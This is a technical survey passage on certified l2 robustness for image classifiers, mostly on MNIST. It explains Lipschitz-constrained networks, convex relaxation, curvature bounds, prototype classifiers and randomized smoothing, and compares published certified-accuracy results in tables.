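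The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Consider a layer that multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, followed by a layer that does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A margin of 2.5 would give a certified radius of 1.77 with the true constant but only 0.018 with the product. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true all the way through a deep network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers.

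A better estimate of L would not help much if the scores really do change quickly. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that image could exceed that distance. In the same comparison, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

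Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) use only the gradients near the image. They take a ball of radius R around x and, for each wrong digit j, divide the lead of y over j by the greatest length of the gradient of F_y − F_j in the ball. The certified radius is the smallest of these nine results, or R if that is smaller. No √2 is needed, because the gradient is already that of the difference between the two scores. If R is large enough, the certified radius is at least as large as the one from a global constant, and it can be much larger where the scores change slowly around the image.

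The hard part is proving an upper bound on the gradient over the whole ball, because sampling a few points cannot establish one. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for two-layer networks, but their mean guarantee on MNIST is 0.48, well below 1.58.

### Layers that preserve length

The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1. Brau and colleagues group the ways of doing this by where the constraint is applied. One way is to add a penalty to the training loss when a weight matrix W is far from orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is far from the identity. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. But a penalty only brings the matrix close to orthogonal, so the constant may still slightly exceed 1. A strict guarantee requires either a formula that turns any trained parameters into a valid matrix or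 an optimiser that keeps the matrix valid at every step.

The simplest such formula divides each matrix by its spectral norm. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but it preserves distances only in the direction it stretches most and shrinks them in the others. If ten layers each keep 80% of the difference between a 3 and an 8, only 11% of it reaches the scores. The margin is then small, and the certificate still divides it by √2, so the certified radius is small too. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) describes the same loss in training, where each layer can shorten the gradient but not lengthen it as it passes back through the network.

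An orthogonal matrix avoids this by preserving length in every direction. One way to make a matrix W orthogonal is to scale it down until its spectral norm is at most 1 and then repeat the step

W ← W · ( I + ½ (I − WᵀW) )

Each step replaces a stretching factor s with s(1.5 − 0.5s²). A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a factor of 1 stays at 1.

Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Li and colleagues build theirs from pieces that split the channels at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, shift one part by a pixel and leave the other in place. This discards nothing, so the output has the same length as the input. The set of all orthogonal convolutions consists of many disconnected regions, and gradient descent cannot move between them. Li and colleagues proved that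 doubling the number of channels solves this for the convolutions they build, because a single region of the larger set then contains an equivalent of every convolution in the smaller set.

The activation function also has to preserve differences between inputs. ReLU turns both −3 and −1 into zero. GroupSort sorts the values in each small group of units, which leaves their l2 norm unchanged. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, keep both ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x, so −3 becomes the pair (0, 3) and −1 becomes (0, 1). They also replace max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, with the l2 norm of all the values in the window.

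On MNIST, orthogonal convolutions improve certified robust accuracy only modestly. Li and colleagues' larger network has 98.69% ordinary accuracy and 56.37% certified robust accuracy at radius 1.58. The same design with layers divided by their spectral norms reaches 98.31% and 53.77%, and an orthogonal network without convolutions reaches 98.71% and 54.46%.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 gives no useful guarantee if the margins are close to zero. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it can make the network's probabilities more confident by magnifying the scores, as defensive distillation did. When the constant is fixed, the network can enlarge its margins only by moving the decision boundary away from the training images.

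To certify an image at radius ε, a network with constant L needs a margin above L√2·ε. One common loss therefore penalises any shortfall:

loss = max( 0, L√2·ε − M(x) )

where M(x) is now the correct digit's lead, which is negative for a misclassified image. For ε = 1.58 and L = 1, the target is 2.23. Li and colleagues used a target of 2.12 on MNIST, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5, so an image that only just met their target in training would not count at 1.58.

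GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an eleventh score to the ten digits, equal to the second-highest score plus L√2·ε. In the earlier example, the eleventh score at radius 1.58 is 1.6 + 2.23 = 3.83. This is below 4.1, so the digit wins and the image has a certificate. At radius 2, the eleventh score is 4.43, and the network abstains. Training with the usual loss on all eleven scores then rewards answers that are both correct and certified. (Later work found errors in GloRo's original certification program, although not in this argument.)

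Some newer losses give less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target. An image with a certified radius of 3 adds no more to certified accuracy at 1.58 than one with a radius of 1.6, so training is better focused on other images than on enlarging its margin.

### A network that stops losing accuracy

Qian and Wegman tested whether limiting a network's Lipschitz constant gives robustness that does not depend on the attacker's effort. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with an l2 limit of 3 on four MNIST networks, including the l-infinity-trained network released by Mądry and colleagues. Their own networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each score. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly.

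| Maximum iterations | L2-nonexpansive | L2-nonexpansive with adversarial training | l-infinity-trained | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| 100 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 91.7 | 70.2 |
| 1,000 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 51.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 7.6 | 0 |

After 1,000 iterations, the l-infinity-trained network looks more than twice as robust as the others. With more iterations, it keeps losing accuracy, while the L2-nonexpansive networks lose almost nothing more. In one case, the attack on the l-infinity-trained network turned a 0 into a 5 at a distance of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations, and at 2.1 after 10,000. Even a million iterations did not reveal that network's full weakness, since the FAB attack left it with 0.2% accuracy at a radius of only 2.

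The guarantee covers too small a radius to explain the stable accuracy that Qian and Wegman attribute to it. The network without adversarial training has an average margin of 2.8, and with a constant of 1 per score this certifies an average radius of only 1.4. A certificate at distance 3 would need a margin of 6. The 20.1% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, like any other attack result. The flat figures do suggest that the attack works properly on this network, unhindered by masked gradients. They also look less exceptional when compared with results from adversarial training for l2. The l2-trained network tested by Croce and Hein kept 17.2% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack at the same distance, on a different sample of images, and fell to 9.6% under PGD with many restarts.

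In the L2-nonexpansive network, images with larger margins were more robust. Among the tenth of test images with the largest margins, 95% survived the attack, compared with 67% in the next tenth. When Qian and Wegman removed the limit on the weights, the average margin rose from 2.8 to 68.3 and accuracy under attack fell to zero. Their changes to pooling and activation also helped. With ordinary max-pooling, the average margin was 1.3 and accuracy after 1,000 attack iterations was 9.9% instead of 20.3%. With ordinary ReLU, that accuracy was 15.1%.

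### Convex relaxation

A Lipschitz certificate uses one number to describe the whole network, whereas convex relaxation tracks all the ways an allowed perturbation could affect a particular image at each layer. This is difficult because each ReLU unit that might switch on or off within the allowed distance doubles the number of cases.

Wong and colleagues, building on a method by Wong and Kolter, first compute limits l and u on each unit's input. If both are negative, the output is zero, and if both are positive, the output equals the input. If l is negative and u is positive, they replace the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle above it. For an input z, the triangle allows any output that is at least 0, at least z, and at most

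u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 2, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the real network, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.67. The relaxed network's possible outputs therefore include all those of the real network and some that the real network cannot produce. Finding the smallest lead of the correct digit over a wrong one is now a convex problem. If that lead is positive for all nine wrong digits, the image has a certificate.

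Solving the convex problem exactly for every image would be slow, so Wong and colleagues use its dual, which gives a lower bound on the lead for any choice of the dual variables. Computing a good choice takes roughly one backward pass through the network, which is fast enough to use in training. The loss depends on the worst scores the relaxation allows, and training produces weights for which the triangles are small.

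The method performs much better under l-infinity perturbations than under l2 perturbations. With an l-infinity limit of 0.1, Wong and colleagues' large MNIST network has an ordinary accuracy of 98.92% and a certified robust accuracy of 96.33%. At l2 radius 1.58, the figures are 88.12% and 44.53%. Network depth and the choice of relaxation seem to matter little. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) used the same method to train fully connected ReLU networks with two, three and four layers, and all three had certified accuracies between 44.2% and 44.7%. A related method gave 43.8% to 45.0%.

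Wong and colleagues also report a much lower l2 robust error, 24.42%, for a cascade of networks. Each network in the cascade labels an image only if it can certify the label, and otherwise passes the image on. As published, this is not a certificate for the cascade. The first network's proof shows that its own label does not change within the radius, but an altered image may fail that network's check, and the next network could then certify a different label. Only the single-network results are comparable with other methods.

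### Curvature bounds

Singla and Feizi start from the slope at the image and limit how quickly that slope can change. A simplified version shows the idea. Let the correct digit's lead over a wrong digit be 2.5, let its gradient at the image have length 1, and suppose that its curvature never exceeds K in any direction. After moving a distance r, the lead is at least

2.5 − r − K·r²/2

This stays positive up to a distance of 1.74 if K is 0.5, but reaches zero at 0.30 if K is 50. A Lipschitz certificate uses the steepest slope found anywhere, whereas this one uses the actual slope at the image and a bound on how much the slope can change from there.

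The full method looks for the point nearest to the image x at which the two digits tie. If f is the lead of the correct digit, the method minimises, over possible points x′,

½‖x′ − x‖₂² + η·f(x′)

for a multiplier η ≥ 0. The distance term curves upwards equally in all directions. The lead may curve downwards, but only by a limited amount, so for small enough η the sum is bowl-shaped and gradient descent finds its true minimum. Every such η gives a valid lower bound on the distance, and the method uses the best one. If the minimum happens to fall exactly where the digits tie, the bound is the exact distance to that tie. This occurred for 44% of MNIST test images on a two-layer network trained to have low curvature, and for 20% on a four-layer one.

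Training matters even more here than for the other methods. At radius 0.5, an ordinary three-layer network with 98.37% accuracy had a certified accuracy of zero. A small penalty on curvature raised this to 88.33%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 97.71%. At radius 1.58, with adversarial training as well, the results were:

| Layers | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68 | 69.79 |
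| 3 | 97.43 | 57.78 |
| 4 | 95.60 | 53.19 |

Certified accuracy falls with depth because the curvature bound for deeper networks multiplies spectral norms together, which gives it the same weakness as the Lipschitz product. The method also needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU because its curvature is zero everywhere except at its corner, where it is infinite.

The 69.79% may be too high for a strict lower bound, because Singla and Feizi appear to compute the certificate only against the digit with the second-highest score. A complete proof has to cover all nine wrong digits, since the boundary with a lower-scoring digit can be closer. The boundary with the second-highest digit is probably the closest in most cases, so any overestimate is probably small.

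### Nearest prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a set of labelled example images, called prototypes, and gives a new image the label of the closest one. Training adjusts the prototypes to improve classification. If the prototypes are the training images themselves, this is the nearest-neighbour classifier.

The simplest certificate follows the ABS formula, which subtracts the distance to the closest correct prototype from the distance to the closest wrong one and halves the result. If the correct prototype is at distance 3 and the wrong one at distance 5, the certified radius is 1. Here the certificate is a real proof because the classifier can check every prototype in a finite list.

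Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, do better by using the positions of the prototypes as well. The points equally far from a correct prototype w and a wrong one v form a flat boundary, and the distance from an image z to that boundary is

( ‖z − v‖₂² − ‖z − w‖₂² ) / ( 2‖w − v‖₂ )

If w and v are 4 apart, the distance is (25 − 9)/8 = 2, twice the simpler estimate. On the paper's MNIST classifier, with 400 prototypes per digit, the simpler estimate averages 0.39 and the exact minimal distance averages 1.99.

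To get the exact distance, Voráček and Hein look for the closest valid image that is at least as near to some wrong prototype as to every correct one. For a single wrong prototype, these conditions are linear, so the search is a quadratic program with one minimum. The formula above rules out most wrong prototypes in advance. This leaves an average of fewer than two quadratic programs per image, which take about half a second. ReLU networks have many on-off patterns, and exact solvers for them have no comparable shortcut. The prototype shortcut requires the classifier to compare images with prototypes by l2 distance. If it uses l1 distance instead, finding the exact l2 distance to an adversarial example becomes NP-hard.

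| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| Earlier prototype method (GLVQ) | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |

These values of robust accuracy are exact. More of the progress comes from better certification than from better training. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues had certified only 34.4% for their GLVQ model at radius 1.58, about half of its exact robust accuracy of 67.1%. The nearest-neighbour row also allows a rare check on attack results. Schott and colleagues' combined attacks left a nearest-neighbour classifier with 53% accuracy at radius 1.5, about one percentage point above the exact figure of 52.1%.

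### Results at radius 1.58

Voráček and Hein also collected published results for neural networks, including accuracy under attack. These networks include a 2022 network with a newer kind of orthogonal convolution, a 2021 network that uses local Lipschitz bounds, and GloRo. The table combines their figures with those above.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
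| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 (exact) |
| Curvature bound, two layers | 98.7 | 69.8 | – |
| GLVQ prototypes | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 (exact) |
| GloRo | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| Newer orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |
| Li and colleagues' orthogonal convolutions | 98.7 | 56.4 | – |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3 | 55.8 | 78.2 |
| Convex relaxation | 88.1 | 44.5 | 67.9 |

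The prototype classifier has the highest certified robust accuracy in the table, at 73.0%, but it may not be the most robust. GloRo's true robust accuracy lies between 62.8% and 81.9%, so it could be higher. For the four networks with both a lower and an upper bound, the gap between the bounds is 14 to 23 percentage points.

### What the proofs cost

Undefended MNIST networks easily reach 99% accuracy. For networks certified at an l2 radius of 1.58, the loss in accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point for Li and colleagues' network to about 11 points for convex relaxation. Wong and colleagues attribute the larger loss to their strong robustness penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves much of the network unused.

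In methods that can adjust the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, one falls steadily as the other rises. When Qian and Wegman varied the weight of their margin term, ordinary accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.9% as accuracy under attack at distance 3 rose from 19.1% to 24.7%. Two training images that are close together but have different labels limit each other's margins, so a network can sometimes gain margin overall by misclassifying one of them. The same tendency helps when labels are unreliable. With three quarters of the MNIST training labels randomised, the L2-nonexpansive network reached 93.1% on the test set, against 75.2% for the best ordinary network.

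Robustness at radius 1.58 does not seem to require much loss of accuracy on MNIST. Wong and colleagues report that images of different digits are at least 3.24 apart, so balls of radius 1.58 around them never overlap, and a classifier could in principle be correct on every image and robust at that radius. The loss of accuracy in practice comes from the available networks and proof methods.

Qian and Wegman raised accuracy to 99.3% with a hybrid in which an ordinary network takes over from the robust one whenever the margin is below 1. The ordinary network handled 6.9% of the test images. Unlike Wong and colleagues' cascade, the hybrid allows a simple certificate, although a smaller one than the robust network has alone. A perturbation of l2 norm ε can reduce the margin by at most 2ε, so an image with margin 2.8 is certain to stay with the robust network, and keep its label, up to a distance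 of 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the robust network alone.

The restrictions on design are harder to measure. Li and colleagues had to leave out batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network and can increase distances, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They also had to treat the image as if its opposite edges touched. Prototypes avoid these restrictions but depend on l2 distance being a sensible measure of how alike two images are. This is not the case on CIFAR-10, where the GLVQ prototypes classify only 48.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

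### Larger networks and fewer digits

Work on Lipschitz networks has mostly moved on to colour photographs. *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), describes networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and one to two billion parameters. The optimiser takes small steps along the set of orthogonal matrices, which avoids rebuilding each matrix with a formula on every pass. In place of convolutions, the network shifts some channels by one pixel horizontally or vertically. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges joined, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their certified accuracy at radius 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. They test on ImageNet, a smaller version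 of it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST.

Deterministic proofs of l2 robustness do not yet extend to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Standard attention, the central component of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

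Researchers still use MNIST to test certifiers, as in the 2026 work on floating-point arithmetic, and sometimes to test new classifiers. Khan and colleagues place a prototype classifier on top of a neural network. They prove that if the prototypes guarantee a radius ε in the network's output space, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L around the image, then the whole classifier is robust up to a radius of ε/L. This would extend prototype certificates to data where raw pixel distances are a poor measure of similarity. But they enforce L only by adding Gaussian noise to training images and penalising outputs that move too far. An attacker can choose a direction that the noise never sampled, so they describe their MNIST results as empirical rather than certified.

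## Statistical proofs by adding Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing turns a vote over many noisy copies of an image into a certificate. The proof holds for any network, so there is no need to control the Lipschitz constant or restrict the layers. But each certificate takes about 100,000 runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. On MNIST, smoothed classifiers have reached a certified robust accuracy of 82.5% at radius 1.5, compared with 75.5% for Voráček and Hein's prototypes.

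### Voting over noisy copies

Take any classifier f, such as an ordinary neural network, and call it the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g labels an image x with the digit that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the digit c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c )

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel. It is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 784-pixel image, its l2 norm is about 28σ, or 14 for σ = 0.5. The certified radius at that noise level cannot in practice exceed about 1.9.

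Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them by sampling, with an allowed error rate α of 0.001:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability. By construction, the bound is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
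4. If p is above ½, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the label that won in step 1 may have won partly by luck, and counting the same copies again would bias the estimate upward. If the label then gets 50,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.498 and the procedure abstains. An abstention counts as a failure in certified robust accuracy, even at radius zero.

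### A half-space is the worst case

Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and gives them each other label with probability at most p_B, where p_B is no larger than p_A. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then assigns label A to every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) is 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1.

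The sampling procedure estimates only p, its lower bound for the top label, and assumes that a single rival could have all the remaining probability, 1 − p. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This simplification can make the radius much smaller. If the top label has probability 0.6 and no other label has more than 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. The two formulas give the same radius when one other label has all the remaining probability.

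The proof is easiest to see with two labels, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of an altered image x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f assigns label A to at least a share p of the first cloud. We need the smallest share of the second cloud to which f could assign label A.

The worst possible f assigns label B where the second cloud is densest relative to the first, because this lowers A's probability in the second cloud the most for a given reduction in the first. The ratio of the second density to the first depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and increases with that distance. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. This argument follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.

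For A to cover a share p of the first cloud, the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Shifting the cloud by δ moves its centre towards the boundary, and A's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 away, so A keeps its majority for any change smaller than that. For example, a change of 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes. Any other f with the same p does at least as well, so the radius is valid for all of them.

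The vote alone cannot prove a radius larger than R, because f could be the half-space, whose label changes just beyond R. Two earlier guarantees for the same kind of smoothing gave smaller radii. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing does not change its answers, and the certificate equals the true minimal distance. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the true distance for its smoothed version may be larger than the certificate.

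The same formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's probability gives a function of the image with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the base network is. If we use these values as scores, their margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). Each score separately has constant L = 1/σ, so the usual certificate of margin/(2L) is exactly R.

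### The limit set by sampling

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when all of them get the same label. The lower bound on that label's probability is then α^(1/n) for n copies, because a label with that true probability would be assigned to all n copies with probability α. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. The table gives the certified radius for several votes.

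| Share of 100,000 votes | Lower bound p | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 99% | 0.989 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| 99.9% | 0.9987 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The last row is an upper limit for every classifier, even one that always answers "7" and is therefore robust at any distance. At σ = 0.25, certified robust accuracy at radius 1 is therefore zero for any network. Taking more copies raises the limit very little. Certifying a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.25, which is 6σ, would take about seven billion copies, all with the same label.

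The practical way to certify larger radii is to add more noise. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.5 requires 99.9% of the votes, while at σ = 1.0 about 94% is enough. But the network then has to recognise digits under twice as much noise.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it may have adversarial examples well within the certified radius, so its prediction from a single run on the image without noise has no robustness guarantee.

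The theorem also applies to the ideal vote, in which the probabilities are known exactly. In practice, a smoothed classifier has to estimate the vote for each image, and Cohen and colleagues use far fewer copies when they need only a label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. They point out that an attacker can exploit this by moving the image to a point just inside the certified radius where the top two labels nearly tie. The theorem guarantees that the right label still has the majority there, but the majority may be so narrow that the classifier usually abstains.

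The error rate of 0.001 applies to each image separately. Over the 10,000 MNIST test images, it allows up to ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is why Cohen and colleagues call the resulting figure "approximate" certified accuracy. Setting α to one in ten million per image would give 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct, and would lower the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. The error rate assumes a single run per image, because repeating the sampling and keeping the largest radius would make false certificates more likely.

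### An attack on the vote

Salman and colleagues designed an attack for smoothed classifiers, called SmoothAdv. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so SmoothAdv works with the base network's probabilities. If F_y is the probability of the correct digit and ε₁ to ε_m are noise samples, the attack searches within a fixed l2 distance of the original for the image x′ that maximises

−log( ( F_y(x′ + ε₁) + … + F_y(x′ + ε_m) ) / m )

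The attack uses projected gradient descent and averages the correct digit's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had tried taking the logarithm for each copy first and then averaging, but that attack was ineffective. Suppose two copies give the correct digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. Lowering the second to 0.000001 almost doubles the average of the negative logarithms, which pushes the optimiser strongly towards that change. But that copy was already misclassified, and the average probability barely changes.

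Salman and colleagues evaluated their classifiers with up to 128 noise samples, finding little benefit from more, and trained them with at most eight. For each training image, they found an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier and trained the base network on noisy copies of it. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates because it does not train the network to handle noise.

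Adversarial training is normally an empirical defence, but the proof here holds however the network was trained. A weak attack during training can lead to smaller certified radii but cannot invalidate the certificates.

### Training for a larger majority

Salman and colleagues did not test SmoothAdv on MNIST, but several later papers did, and they compared it with other ways to train the base network. The simplest of these, from Cohen and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the training images.

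*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) includes the certified radius in the training loss. For each correctly classified image, the loss penalises any shortfall from a target radius. Like SmoothAdv, the method replaces votes with average probabilities so that the loss has a gradient. Radii above the target add nothing to this penalty, which keeps training stable because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as a probability approaches 1.

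Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalise the network when it gives different predictions for noisy copies of the same image, to make the vote closer to unanimous. Two noisy copies per training image are enough, and training requires no adversarial attack.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *SmoothMix* that smoothed classifiers can be more confident about adversarial examples than about real images. On CIFAR-10, the correct label had an average probability of 66.4% on unaltered images, while the most likely wrong label averaged 82.0% on adversarial examples found within a distance of 5. A confident wrong prediction has a large certified radius, which limits the certified radius of the real image nearby. SmoothMix trains on blends of each image with such an adversarial example, using target probabilities that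 become more even as the blend moves away from the image.

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) adjusts training to each image. If the network classifies noisy copies of an image well, the method uses an attack to make the copies harder, then trains on the worst of them. If not, it tends to leave out the copies with the highest loss, so that the network is not trained on images that the noise has ruined.

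### Certified accuracy on MNIST

All of these papers use LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and add the same amount of noise in training and certification. With noise as the only addition to ordinary training, the percentages of test images certified at each radius are:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
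| 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 43.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 96.3 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 46.2 | 32.5 | 10.9 |

Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero because of the sampling limit, not because of the classifiers. At σ = 0.25, 93.3% of images are certified at radius 0.75, and many of them would probably still be robust at 1.0, but 100,000 copies are too few to prove it. Doubling the noise to 0.5 does not reduce ordinary accuracy and extends the certifiable range to 1.9. Doubling it again lowers accuracy by three points at radius zero and eight at radius 1.5, and raises it only at radii above about 1.75.

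Better training makes the most difference near the ceiling. There is little room for improvement at σ = 0.25, where the best result at radius 0.75 is 97.0%, from a version of SmoothMix. The next table covers the two higher noise levels.

| Training | σ = 0.5: radius 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | σ = 1.0: radius 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 99.2 | 67.3 | 43.6 | 96.3 | 59.4 | 32.5 | 10.9 |
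| MACER | 98.5 | 72.2 | 54.0 | 91.6 | 55.7 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| Consistency | 99.2 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 99.0 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 95.8 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 22.2 |
| SmoothMix | 98.7 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 44.8 | 28.9 |
| Confidence-aware | 98.6 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 93.2 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 30.0 |

At σ = 0.5, confidence-aware training improves certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by 27 points over training with noise alone, and loses less than one point of ordinary accuracy. The trade-off is worse at σ = 1.0, where the methods with the best results at radius 2.5 have lower ordinary accuracy than SmoothAdv.

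A single training setting can move a classifier along this trade-off. In confidence-aware training at σ = 1.0, raising the weight of the worst-case loss from 0 to 4 increases certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 12.2% to 33.4% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 96.6% to 87.2%. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 stays between 61.7% and 64.9% over this range. Too large a weight can also reduce accuracy at every radius. Raising the consistency penalty's weight from 20 to 25 lowers ordinary accuracy from 93.0% to 73.2% and certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 23.4% to 14.5%.

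The size of a reported gain depends on the baseline. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5, Zhai and colleagues reported 57% for noise-only training and 73% for MACER, a gain of 16 points. Their baseline was their own program with the robustness term switched off. In the later comparison above, MACER's result is almost the same, but noise-only training reaches 67.3%, so the gain shrinks to five points.

At moderate radii, these results are better than those of the deterministic methods. None of the smoothing papers reports certified accuracy at radius 1.58, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the figure for confidence-aware training must lie between 71.1% and 82.5%. Interpolation gives about 79%. The prototype classifier has 73.0% at that radius, and the best deterministic result for a neural network is 69.8%. At radius 2 the prototype classifier is better, with 56.1% compared with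 at most 48.4% for confidence-aware training at any tested setting. An intermediate noise level might do better there. With σ = 0.75 the largest certifiable radius would be 2.86, but the papers tested only σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

### Fewer copies

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. LeNet is much smaller than the networks they used, but certifying the whole MNIST test set with smoothing still takes about a billion runs of it. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one run per image. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues found that their Lipschitz networks were about 600 times faster than smoothing for comparable certificates when labelling every pixel of a street scene.

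Additional copies increase the radius by less and less. If all copies agree, 100 of them certify a radius of 1.50σ, 1,000 certify 2.46σ and 10,000 certify 3.20σ. Several methods therefore use fewer copies on easy images and more on images where the vote is close. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes some of these methods, which look for the smallest number of copies needed to certify a chosen radius. For a radius of 1σ, 40 unanimous copies are enough. A method that checks the count repeatedly and stops when the result is favourable has to correct for the repeated checks, or it will exceed its stated error rate.

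Other recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to remove the need to train the base network on noise, so that existing networks could get certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the number of runs from 2,000 to 51 in one setting, with 50 for the label and one for the certificate. That setting involves inserted elements rather than l2 changes, so the saving may not carry over to MNIST. The method also limits only the average error rate and gives no guarantee for each image.

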